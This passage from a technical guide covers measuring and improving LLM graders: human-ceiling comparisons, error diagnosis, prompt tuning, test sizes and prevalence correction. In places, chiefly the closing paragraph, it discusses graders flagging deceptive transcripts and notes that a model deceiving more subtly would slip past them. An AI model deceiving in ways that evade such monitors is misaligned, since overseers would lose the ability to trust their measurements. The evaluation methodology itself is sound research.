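| As accurate as one rater | 90% | 82% |
| At the ceiling | 100% | 90% |

In this example, a grader that is right 80% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as an expert and scores 74% against a ceiling of 90%. With only 100 transcripts, it would still usually pass the Alternative Annotator Test at the expert margin. That may be a sensible result for a team choosing between a cheap grader and another expensive expert, but a team deciding whether to keep improving the grader has to compare its score with the ceiling.

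### Why a percentage of the human ceiling flatters the grader

Some papers divide the grader's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other and report the result as a percentage of the human ceiling. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve drawings, charts and scans. A grader built on GPT-6 Luna opens the finished files and marks each criterion on an expert's list as passed or failed. To check it, three experts independently marked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of the marks and the grader agreed with experts on 96.2%, which the paper describes as 96.4% of the agreement between people.

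By the same figures, the grader disagrees with people on 3.8% of marks and people disagree with each other on 0.2%, so the grader disagrees about 19 times as often. That multiple is imprecise because experts disagree so rarely, but it is still six at the ends of the two 95% intervals most favourable to the grader. The accuracy limit here is between 99.8% and 99.9%, so nearly all of the grader's errors could in principle be removed.

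A ratio of accuracies hides this because most of the agreement in both figures is easy to get. Two people who passed criteria at the observed rates but otherwise marked at random would agree on 57.6% of them, so a grader that did not use the work at all could reach 58% of this ceiling. The ratio can also be the same in very different situations. A grader that matches raters on 79% of transcripts when they match each other on 82% also scores 96%, but disagrees with them only 1.2 times as often as they disagree with each other. Reporting the two disagreement rates side by side avoids the problem.

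Singh and colleagues break the errors down by type, which is more useful than the percentage. Measured against the experts' majority verdict, 2.4% of all marks were false passes and 1.4% were false fails. The experts failed only about a third of the criteria, so the grader passed 7.1% of the criteria they failed and failed 2.1% of those they passed.

Many of the false passes came from leniency in borderline cases, such as giving credit for a correct figure in the file when the model's final answer was different. False fails came from requiring exact wording where experts would not have, or from reading the code of an interactive page without running it. The experts could also see the original task files, which the grader couldn't, although the criteria were written so that grading wouldn't require them.

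These errors affect comparisons between models as well as individual marks. If the two error rates were the same for every model, a model that should pass 50% of the criteria would score 52.5%, and one that should pass 90% would score 88.8%. The measured gap between them would be 36 points instead of 40.

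## Tracing the remaining errors to their cause

Five tests can help show why a grader falls short of the accuracy limit. The easiest two are comparing errors on unanimous and split items and checking the direction of the errors, because they use only labels and verdicts the team already has. The next two, rerunning the grader and trying other prompts and models, need computing time. Relabelling comes last because it takes up raters' time.

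### Errors on unanimous items

When raters disagree about a transcript, a mismatch between the grader and the reference label could be an error in either. When several raters have independently given the same label, the label is much less likely to be a chance mistake, so the mismatch is probably the grader's error. The team should therefore compute the grader's error rate separately for unanimous and split items.

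Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, did this for MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their grader was Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, and they took its most common answer over 20 runs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the grader and the majority label, so the grader looked about as good as a person. Separating the items by human agreement gives a different impression:

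| People who agreed | Share of items | Grader matches the majority | Grader's errors per 100 items in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 89% | 6.4 |
| Four | 25% | 78% | 5.5 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 61% | 6.2 |

About a third of the grader's errors were on items where all five people agreed. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the grader got 20% of the unanimous items wrong. Elangovan and colleagues reused prompts from earlier work without tuning them, so these errors could come from the prompt or the model.

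Comparing the grader with people separately on unanimous and split items is misleading. People agree perfectly on unanimous items only because the researchers selected the items for it, and a sixth person would sometimes dissent too. On split items, the comparison favours the grader. If two people disagree on a yes/no question, their agreement is zero, but any third label, even a random one, will match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated labels that a random grader can appear to do better than people when many items are split. The grader's error rate on unanimous items, which is 11% for MNLI, is the figure to use.

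How much that figure proves depends on the number of raters. In the earlier sample, raters in general are evenly divided on 36% of transcripts and agree on the rest. Some of the evenly divided transcripts will get unanimous labels by chance, and a perfect grader will disagree with half of those labels. It will therefore appear to be wrong on 11% of unanimous transcripts with two raters, 6% with three and 2% with five. An 11% error rate is strong evidence of avoidable mistakes if there are five raters, but if there are two, it could come from chance agreement in the labels.

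Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, report a similar breakdown for UPHELD, a set of about 30,000 candidate replies in dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Five people compared each candidate with the reply that the scriptwriter had written. The grader's agreement with the most common human score rose with the number of people who had chosen that score:

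| People who chose the most common score | Yes/no grader | Grader scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Three or four | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. If so, the rise doesn't show what causes the errors, because a grader with a poor prompt or a weak model would also make more mistakes on difficult items. The bottom row is more useful. Even where all five people agreed, the yes/no grader fell 7 points short of full agreement and the 1-to-5 grader 37 points short, though part of the difference between the graders arises because exact agreement is harder on a longer scale.

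### The direction of the errors

Random variation between raters tends to put some labels too high and others too low. If nearly all of a grader's scores differ from the labels in the same direction, something else must be causing most of the errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides an extreme example. It tested graders on 5,003 judgements from seven public benchmarks. One of them, Jev, is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev matched only 13.4% of the labels on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners that two trained raters scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. In 99.5% of its errors, Jev's score was below the label.

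Part of this came from how Rao and Callison-Burch built the labels. They averaged the two raters' scores and rounded halves up, which raised the labels by 0.23 levels on average. Jev's scores were 1.25 levels below the rounded labels and 1.01 below the unrounded averages, so it was much stricter than the raters either way. Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type, was 0.46 levels below the rounded labels but only 0.23 below the unrounded averages. Half of Decider's apparent strictness came from rounding, so a team should check for this before editing the prompt.

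Adding a constant to every score shows how many errors come from strictness alone. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised all of Jev's ELLIPSE scores by one level, its exact matches rose from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% rate at which the two raters matched each other. They chose the shift using the same essays, which slightly inflates the result. Jev's weighted kappa with the labels also rose, from 0.15 to 0.34, but stayed below the 0.50 between the raters, partly because Jev used too narrow a range of scores.

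Yes/no labels need more care because random mistakes go mostly in one direction when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive and a rater mislabels 4% of each kind at random. She will wrongly label 38 transcripts "yes" and 2 "no". A perfect grader will seem to have missed 38 cases of deception and wrongly flagged 2. The team can avoid most of this distortion by checking the direction of the grader's errors only on transcripts where the raters were unanimous, since three raters will hardly ever all make the same random mistake on one transcript.

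The direction of the errors, combined with the level of human agreement, can also reveal a problem in the labels. On LFQA, a benchmark of answers to everyday questions, Jev matched the factuality label on 4 of 23 unanimous answers and 44 of 95 split ones, the reverse of what rater noise would produce. The raters gave the top level, "entirely accurate", to 50 of 120 answers, whereas Jev gave it to 12 of 118. Rao and Callison-Burch quote two answers that two of the three raters placed at the top level even though each contained a clear error, such as the claim that an SD card needs no power supply. The raters had either missed these errors or considered them too small to count. A new prompt could raise the grader's score on such answers only by making the grader equally lenient, which would contradict the written rubric.

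Errors can also cluster in one part of a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev and three language models on the ELLIPSE essays. The graders were least accurate on grammar, where they matched between 0.4% and 19% of the labels, and most accurate on cohesion, where they matched 36% to 45%. The grammar levels differ only in words like "many", "some" and "minimal", but the cohesion levels name features that a reader can find in the essay. Trained raters may have learned how many mistakes count as "some" for a learner, and the rubric didn't give the graders that standard. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory because they arrived at it by inspecting the errors and didn't test a rewritten rubric.

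*TamilEOT* has a clearer case of an ambiguous question, this time in the labels. The first labels for its telephone clips came from a rule based on pauses and changes of speaker. A listener who didn't know those labels agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" ones but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. The listener had judged whether the sentence was complete, but the rule reflected whether the speaker was going to continue. The answers differ whenever someone finishes one sentence and starts another. More raters or a better model would not have helped until the project chose one question.

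### Variation between runs

A grader may be wrong about a transcript on one run and right on the next, as repeated scoring of Bloom's transcripts showed for GPT-5. To measure this, the team runs the same prompt twice on the same transcripts and counts the verdicts that change.

The count also limits how much accuracy the team can gain from a majority vote over many runs. Let *c* be the probability of the grader's most common verdict on a transcript. If that verdict is correct, voting removes an error that occurs with probability 1 − *c*. Two runs differ on the transcript with probability at least 1 − *c*. Averaged over all transcripts, the gain in accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of verdicts that change between two runs. For yes/no verdicts that rarely change, the gain is at most about half that share.

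Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items from the benchmarks with graded levels, and it gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them. Voting across repeated runs could add up to 13 points of accuracy on items like these, though the sample is small. Claude 3 Sonnet could gain much less from voting on MNLI, where its 20 runs agreed at an alpha of 0.96 even though Elangovan and colleagues had set a high temperature to encourage variation. Nearly all of its errors would therefore recur.

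In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two locally run graders scored each of 300 responses three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their scores were also too high, by an average of 23 points for LLaMA and 9.5 for Qwen. More runs would have produced almost the same wrong scores.

### Changing the prompt and the model

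Once the team has ruled out random variation, it can run every combination of several prompts and models on the same items. Errors that disappear with a new prompt are prompt-limited, and those that disappear only with a different model are model-limited. The prompts need to differ in substance, such as how they define the behaviour or whether they include labelled examples, because paraphrases of one bad definition will probably all fail in the same way.

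Some errors will disappear by luck. If a model grades a transcript correctly 10% of the time whatever the prompt, it has a 41% chance of grading it correctly with at least one of five prompts. Running each prompt several times and using the majority verdict removes most of these false successes.

Counting only the errors that a change fixes is misleading, because the change can also introduce errors that cancel the gain. Khan and Misri (2026) trained the same small classifier four times on the same data in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, changing only the random seed. All four versions were 86.8% or 86.9% accurate, but pairs of them gave different answers on 9.5% of the items on average. Two grader prompts could differ just as much without either being better. The team should count both the errors a change fixes and the errors it introduces, and confirm any gain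 on items that nobody consulted when writing the prompt.

The output format alone can greatly affect how well a grader agrees with human raters. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, a yes/no grader's verdicts correlated at 0.40 with human ratings of content, but at 0.23 when the grader also had to explain its verdict. For a grader that scored from 1 to 5, adding an explanation made almost no difference (0.26 without and 0.28 with). Subasic and colleagues also found that the human raters' own instructions worked less well as a grader prompt than prompts written for the grader. A team that has tried only the raters' instructions therefore hasn't shown that the model is what limits its grader's accuracy.

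Switching models can have an even larger effect. With the same description of each criterion, the graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched very different shares of the ELLIPSE labels:

| Grader | Exact matches with the label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| Decider, choosing a level | 47.1% |
| Decider, rounding its expected score | 51.0% |

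One model could evidently get close to the raters' 51.4% agreement using only the written descriptions, though Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why it did so much better than the others. The essays are public, so any of the models may have seen them in training.

Even so, the table doesn't prove that Luna is model-limited, because the prompt could also be causing its errors. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't vary the prompt's wording or show the graders sample essays, and Luna's matches rose to 46.8% when they added one level to all its scores. A prompt with an example essay for each level might have much the same effect, and they propose testing this in a follow-up experiment.

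Errors that persist across every prompt and model are the hardest to interpret. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the three language models' answers on the same items. The models had given the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. On the benchmarks with several raters, 62 of 72 such errors were on split items, so noisy labels may account for many of them. The other 10 were on unanimous items, where missing information could be responsible. The team can test for that by giving the grader everything the raters saw. But models with similar training data can also share mistakes, so a label isn't necessarily wrong because every model contradicts it.

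### Relabelling disputed and undisputed items

To find out whether the labels are wrong, the team asks new raters to label the disputed items, where the grader's verdict differs from the reference label. The new raters shouldn't see either. The team should also mix in undisputed items without marking them, because rechecking only disputed items can raise the grader's score but not lower it.

With yes/no labels, changing any label that differs from the grader's answer makes the two match. If a grader matches 82 of 100 labels and someone relabels the other 18 by tossing a coin, its measured accuracy rises to 91% on average.

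Even a flawless expert would produce a misleading gain, though a smaller one. Suppose 10 of the 100 original labels are wrong and the grader makes the same mistake on 5 of them. The 82 matches then include 77 correct verdicts and 5 shared mistakes, and the grader is right on 5 of the 18 disputed items. If the expert corrects only the disputed labels, measured accuracy rises to 87%. If she corrects all the wrong labels, it stays at 82%, which is the grader's true accuracy.

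The team can estimate the corrected figure from a sample. For a yes/no rubric, let *D* be the share of items in dispute. Let *x* be the share of relabelled disputed items on which the new label matches the grader, and *y* the share of relabelled undisputed items on which the new label contradicts both the grader and the old label. Then

corrected accuracy = *Dx* + (1 − *D*)(1 − *y*).

In the example, *D* is 0.18, *x* is 5/18 and *y* is 5/82, which gives 82%. With 100 relabelled items of each kind, the margin of error is about 4 points. Most of it comes from the undisputed items, because each one represents a larger part of the evaluation, so relabelling only a handful of them isn't enough. The formula also treats the new labels as correct, so a majority of three or more new raters is safer than a single rater, whose random mistakes would distort both *x* and *y*.

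It is easy to make a one-sided check without noticing. For *TamilEOT*, seven AI models labelled 197 clips that a listener had already labelled. All seven contradicted the listener on three clips, and a second listen showed that the models were right. Correcting those three labels raised each model's agreement with the listener by 1.5 points. The correction was reasonable and its effect was small, but nobody would have rechecked a clip that the listener and the models had all got wrong.

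### How much of the error each cause explains

Each wrong label can cause at most one mismatch. In *TamilEOT*, an estimated 2.9% of labels are wrong and the best model fails to match 13.9%, so wrong labels explain at most 21% of the mismatches. The model's size explains some of the rest. Of six changes to the training, only using a larger model helped, raising accuracy from 83.7% to 86.1%. That gain of 2.4 points is probably real, since three training runs with identical settings differed by at most 0.87 points.

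A second set of labels for the same items allows a closer estimate of how many errors are linked to label disagreement. Khan and Misri's classifier answers questions with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. One language model wrote the 1,065 test items and their labels, and a model from another family labelled the items independently. The two models disagreed on 37 items. The classifier made 140 errors on average, about 15 of them on those 37 items, and Khan and Misri conclude that label disagreement explains 11% of its errors.

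That share is slightly too high, because the classifier was wrong on 12.2% of the undisputed items and at that rate would have made four or five errors on the 37 disputed ones anyway. Khan and Misri also report that accuracy rises from 86.9% to 88.0% if an answer counts as correct when it matches either labeller. This correction is also one-sided, because accepting a second answer can't lower the accuracy. Against the second labeller alone, accuracy was lower, at about 85.9%. Both labellers were language models and the messages were synthetic, so the 11% is not evidence about human labels, and mistakes that the two models shared would not show up as disagreement.

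Label noise explains almost none of the graders' errors in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. The nine human raters agreed so closely (the average correlation between pairs was 0.967) that a perfect grader could reach a correlation of nearly 1 with their average rating. LLaMA reached 0.275 and Qwen 0.340. The models' scores hardly changed across repeated runs, so the likely causes are the prompt and the models themselves.

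Both models received the same prompt, so the study can't fully separate these two causes, but the results by subject give some indication. On mathematics, LLaMA's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.03 and Qwen's at 0.51. With 60 responses per subject, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so LLaMA itself was probably part of the problem. On writing, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.13. Either both models were poor judges of writing or the prompt was inadequate for both, and only testing other prompts could show which.

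For a set of dialogue replies called USR Topical-Chat, Rao and Callison-Burch sorted all 117 of Jev's errors by cause:

| Where the error occurred | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores on which the raters had split | 63 | 54% |
| Replies that raters credited with using a fact when the context contained none | 16 | 14% |
| Replies that raters marked as not understandable, apparently by a stricter rule than the written one | 17 | 15% |
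| All others | 21 | 18% |

Rater noise probably didn't cause the 33 mismatches with human labels in the two middle rows. The raters were almost unanimous on the replies without a fact, so they seem to have followed a convention that the rubric didn't mention. The 54% is an upper limit on what rater noise can explain, because a grader also makes mistakes of its own on items that divide people. Rao and Callison-Burch identified the unwritten conventions by studying these same errors, so the unexplained share would probably be higher on new data.

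### Patterns and their likely causes

Several causes can affect the same grader, so the team should look for these patterns separately in each rubric category and each transcript type.

| Pattern in the errors | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on split items, in both directions, under every prompt and model | Rater noise | New raters, working blind, also split on these items |
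| On unanimous items, nearly all in one direction | The grader is stricter or more lenient than the raters | Shifting every score or moving the threshold removes most of them |
| Different errors each time the grader runs | Random variation | A majority vote over several runs is more accurate |
| Disappear under another prompt with the same model | Prompt | The new prompt also does better on new items |
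| Survive every prompt but disappear with another model | Model | The other model still does better after several runs of each |
| Survive every prompt and model, and the raters saw more than the grader | Missing information | Giving the grader the same material removes them |
| Concentrated in one category on which the raters agree with each other | Unclear rubric or unwritten convention | Raters can state the missing rule, and adding it removes the errors |
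| On unanimous items where every model contradicts the label | A mistake shared by the raters or by the models | Experts relabel these items blind, mixed with undisputed ones |

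## Deciding whether another round of prompt tuning is worth it

Another round of tuning is worthwhile if the possible gain is large enough to detect and to justify the work. Suppose a grader scores 85% on 200 labelled transcripts and the labels limit measured accuracy to 90%. A new prompt can then add at most 5 points, and less if some errors come from the grading model or from missing information. If the old and new prompts give different verdicts on 10% of transcripts, a test on 200 transcripts will fail to detect even the full 5-point gain more than a third of the time.

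### What prompt changes have achieved

Tuning can help a lot when a team moves a prompt from one model to another. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a grader at Dropbox that rates from 1 to 5 how relevant a document is to a search query. The team had tuned its prompt by hand for OpenAI's o3 and wanted to use a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b. They adapted the prompt with DSPy, an open-source tool that searches for prompts that score better on a chosen measure. This cut the average squared gap from human ratings from 8.83 to 4.86 on a scale of 0 to 100. If 100 stands for the largest possible gap of four points, the typical gap fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Adapting the prompt took one to two days instead of one to two weeks. Wang and Meyerzon don't report how many ratings these figures are based on or whether DSPy had already used them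 to tune the prompt.

Some of the gain from tuning can come from fixing the format of responses. When Wang and Meyerzon tried a much smaller model, gemma-3-12b, 358 of its 856 responses broke the required format and were counted as fully wrong. Optimization cut the number of malformed responses to 9 and lowered the error from 46.88 to 17.26. If a malformed response scores the maximum error of 100, the original 358 account for about 42 of the 46.88 points. The error on valid responses would then have risen from about 9 to 16, perhaps because the cases that initially got malformed responses were harder.

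The same prompt edits can help one model and not another. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models as graders on three writing tasks from a collection of more than 21,000 school essays. The models scored each essay on four or five criteria, each in a separate call. The edited prompts added three example essays and some context. The table gives agreement with human scores, averaged across the criteria and measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of essays in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

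| Writing task | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 3.1 70B before | Llama 3.1 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

After the prompt edits, GPT-4o improved significantly on all 13 criteria. Llama got significantly worse on three of the five criteria in task 1, hardly changed on task 4 and improved slightly on task 6. The two models then scored almost the same on every task, so the edits may have removed errors that only GPT-4o was making. A team that had tested the edits only on GPT-4o would have overestimated how much they would help Llama.

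When a strong model already has a good prompt, further edits may add very little. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had also marked each student's exam. The best grader, a Gemini 3 Flash model, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison favours the model because an average is less noisy than a single mark. If human errors are independent and roughly normal, a third person would be about 2.3 points from that average. The best grader still did better than a human in a test that allowed for this advantage.

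Habibullah and colleagues also tested a cheaper model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with parts of the prompt removed one at a time. Dropping the grading guidelines or the breakdown of marks changed the error by at most 0.12 points. Turning on the model's reasoning mode closed about three quarters of the gap to the best grader.

A short edit can also make a grader much less accurate. Habibullah and colleagues added three sentences telling the grader to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit to code that doesn't run. Error rose above 8 points for 14 of 17 open models, and three of these gave almost every student zero. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same sentences made ten models worse but seven better. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, and the harsh instructions partly corrected this. An edit that works by cancelling a bias can therefore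 fail on transcripts where the bias is different.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself, largely removed this sensitivity. After light training on about 3,900 marked examples from both exams, five small open models agreed with the human markers at least as well as another person would. Harsh instructions then changed their error by at most 0.32 points. Fine-tuning needs far more labels than most prompt tuning, but it may suit a team whose grader becomes unreliable whenever someone edits the prompt.

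### How small a gain the labelled set can detect

When a team compares two prompts on the same transcripts, only the transcripts where the verdicts differ show which prompt is better. With a yes/no rubric, exactly one prompt matches the label on each of these. If the verdicts differ on 10% of all transcripts, with the new prompt matching the label on 6% and the old one on 4%, the new prompt's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher.

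Let *d* be the share of transcripts on which the verdicts differ and *g* the gain in accuracy. The number of transcripts needed to detect the gain is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²)/*g*².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. With *d* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.02, the team needs about 1,950 transcripts.

Wrong labels raise the number of transcripts needed to detect a gain. When the new prompt is right but the label is wrong, the transcript counts against the new prompt. If a tenth of yes/no labels are wrong, and the label errors are unrelated to the prompts' errors, a real gain of 2 points appears as 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.10), or 1.6 points. Detecting a 1.6-point gain takes about 3,050 transcripts.

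The next table gives the smallest real gain, in percentage points, that a test has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Test transcripts | Verdicts differ on 10% | Verdicts differ on 20% | Differ on 10%, a tenth of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Many published gains come from tests too small to confirm them. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tuned a grader for a research assistant at AstraZeneca by adding labelled examples from 20 questions to the prompt. On 10 other questions, with four scores per question, the grader's agreement with the majority vote of five experts rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

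Each of the 40 scores could earn no credit, half credit or full credit for agreement, so the whole gain equals five half-credit steps. Even if five scores improved and none got worse, the result could be chance, since five flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. The test questions may also have been too similar to the tuning questions, because the 30 labelled questions came from a set of 100 that included four reworded versions of each of 20 originals.

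Wahi's last prompt change has the same weakness. Even if it had corrected three of the 54 scores and spoiled none, the result could have been chance, because three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time.

Larger gains can be uncertain too. Huynh and colleagues added three examples to a prompt for scoring how well a response followed instructions overall. On 250 responses, agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.58 for Llama, but neither gain was significant. For correlations and other measures without a simple formula for the uncertainty, a team can use the bootstrap to get an interval for the gain, provided it scores both prompts on the same resampled transcripts each time.

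### How choosing the best prompt exaggerates its accuracy

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and measures them on the same 100 transcripts. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the highest measured accuracy will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or 6.7 points, above the true 85%.

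Real prompts share many errors, which reduces the false gain from picking the best one. If any two of the 20 prompts differ on 10% of transcripts, the best will score about 4.2 points too high on a sample of 100 transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts, the false gain is 1.3 points for these prompts and 2.1 points for prompts with unrelated errors. Trying more prompts increases the false gain, to an expected 9 points with 100 prompts, 100 transcripts and unrelated errors.

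In the exam study, several prompt variations seemed to beat the best grader, whose figure of 1.64 came from all 570 students. But Habibullah and colleagues tested these variations on only the first 100 students, and they attribute the apparent gains to the small sample.

An optimizer can also raise the score on the tuning examples without improving results on others. In Dropbox's early experiments, it did this by copying keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the examples into the prompt. Some candidate prompts also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon added rules against copying from the examples and changing the scale.

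### Separate sets for tuning and testing

A team can avoid most of this exaggeration by dividing its labelled transcripts into three sets. People or an optimizer use the grader's errors on the tuning set to write new prompts. The team then compares the new prompts on a selection set and chooses one. Finally, it compares the chosen prompt with the current one on a test set that nobody has looked at.

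The tuning set can be small, since a few dozen errors are often enough to suggest an edit. Most of the labels should go to the test set, because detecting a small gain takes many labels. All transcripts from one scenario, including reworded versions, belong in the same set. If the team reads the test errors and edits the prompt again, the test transcripts become part of the tuning set, and the next round needs new transcripts for testing.

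These precautions don't help if one person labelled all three sets, because a prompt tuned to that person's habits will also score better on the test set. The effect could be large. When Granqvist and colleagues' experts judged whether 30 answers stayed within the assistant's intended scope, one expert marked a single answer as falling short and another marked 13. A prompt tuned to the second expert would become much stricter, and this would look like an improvement when tested on more of her labels.

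Granqvist and colleagues used the majority vote of all five experts, which reduces the influence of any one expert. A team with only one main rater can have a second person label part of the test set. If a new prompt gains 6 points against the first rater's labels and 1 point against the second's, most of the gain probably comes from matching the first rater's habits. Matching them may still be right if the first rater wrote the rubric and her judgement is the intended standard.

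A single instruction can have the same problem. In later work on the o3 grader, Dropbox's team turned people's explanations of errors into short rules and let DSPy choose which to include. One example is to take at least a point off most documents more than a year old. Before adopting a rule like this, a team should check that other raters would apply it too.

### What a point of accuracy costs

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares ways to improve a grader on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark where the grader must pick the best of several answers. An earlier abstract of this work, *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), reports separate results for the two changes that helped. GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% before either change. Adding criteria for each type of task to the prompt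 gained 3.0 points at almost no extra cost. Combining several scores for each answer gained 9.8 points but made grading cost five times as much.

Together, the two changes reached 83.6% accuracy at 5.3 times the original cost. When Lail and Markham added a calibration step and a second model, accuracy fell to 82.6% and the cost rose to 6.8 times the original. A smaller model with the same criteria and eight scores per answer reached 85.8% at about a quarter of the cost of the larger model's best result. Switching models was therefore a better use of money than adding more techniques to the larger one. Combining scores also reduced ties between answers, so the gain may be smaller for a grader that gives a yes/no verdict on one transcript at a time.

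The labels needed to confirm a small gain can cost more than the prompt edit that produces it. At $2 a label, confirming a 2-point gain with 1,950 test transcripts costs $3,900. Confirming a 1-point gain under the same conditions takes about 7,850 transcripts and costs $15,700. But if two graders differ on 20% of transcripts and one is 10 points more accurate, about 150 transcripts are enough, at a cost of $300. It makes sense to try changes that could have a large effect, such as a different model or a new definition of the behaviour, before minor changes in wording.

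Running costs matter too. A prompt edit that doesn't lengthen the prompt doesn't add to them, but combining several runs makes every transcript more expensive to grade. If one run costs 2 cents, combining five adds $800 for every 10,000 transcripts.

### What it is worth when measuring how often a behaviour occurs

If a team only wants to know how often a behaviour occurs, it can correct for the grader's average errors without removing them. This takes two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of true negatives that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

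corrected frequency = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85 and it flags 24% of transcripts, the corrected frequency of the behaviour is (0.24 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15), or about 13%. The raw figure is nearly twice as high because most transcripts don't contain the behaviour and the grader wrongly flags 15% of those.

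A better grader makes the corrected estimate more precise. Let *n* be the number of graded transcripts, *p* the share flagged and θ the true frequency. Let *q*₁ be the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ labelled positives, and *q*₀ the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ labelled negatives. The variance of the corrected frequency is about

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

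The first term comes from grading a limited number of transcripts. The other two, the calibration error, come from estimating the grader's specificity and sensitivity from a limited number of human labels.

If the behaviour occurs in half of the transcripts and the team ignores calibration error, raising both sensitivity and specificity from 0.85 to 0.88 reduces the variance by a factor of (0.76/0.70)², or 1.18. Grading 18% more transcripts would have the same effect and usually costs much less than a round of tuning. If the behaviour occurs in only 5% of transcripts, the same improvement is equivalent to grading 34% more transcripts. In that case, raising specificity alone is equivalent to grading 24% more, and raising sensitivity alone to grading only 8% more, so a team measuring a rare behaviour should concentrate on reducing false flags.

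Calibration error makes tuning more valuable because grading more transcripts doesn't reduce it. Suppose the behaviour occurs half the time, the grader's true positive and true negative rates are both 0.85, and the team has 2,000 graded transcripts and 200 human-labelled ones, half of them positive. The margin of error is 7.7 points, and unlimited grading would reduce it only to 7.1. Raising both rates to 0.88 would reduce it to 6.6 without more grading. It would also reduce calibration error as much as adding 42% more human labels.

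The team could also estimate the frequency directly from the 200 human labels. If those came from a random sample, the margin of error would be 6.9 points, slightly smaller than the grader's would be even with unlimited transcripts. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity starts to reduce the number of human labels needed when both exceed 85.4% for a behaviour that occurs half the time, or about 96% for one that occurs 5% of the time. Tuning is therefore especially valuable if it can take a grader past the threshold for the behaviour being measured.

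Many graders haven't reached the accuracy limit. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none of the models reduced the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings reduced the number of labels needed on a text benchmark, and none did on a benchmark with images.

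An accurate grader didn't always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

The correction is still valid when the behaviour is more common in the labelled set than in the evaluation, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that several alternative estimators become biased in this situation. But if a new model deceives more subtly than the one that produced the labelled transcripts, the grader's sensitivity will probably fall, and a correction that uses the old sensitivity will underestimate how often the new model deceives.

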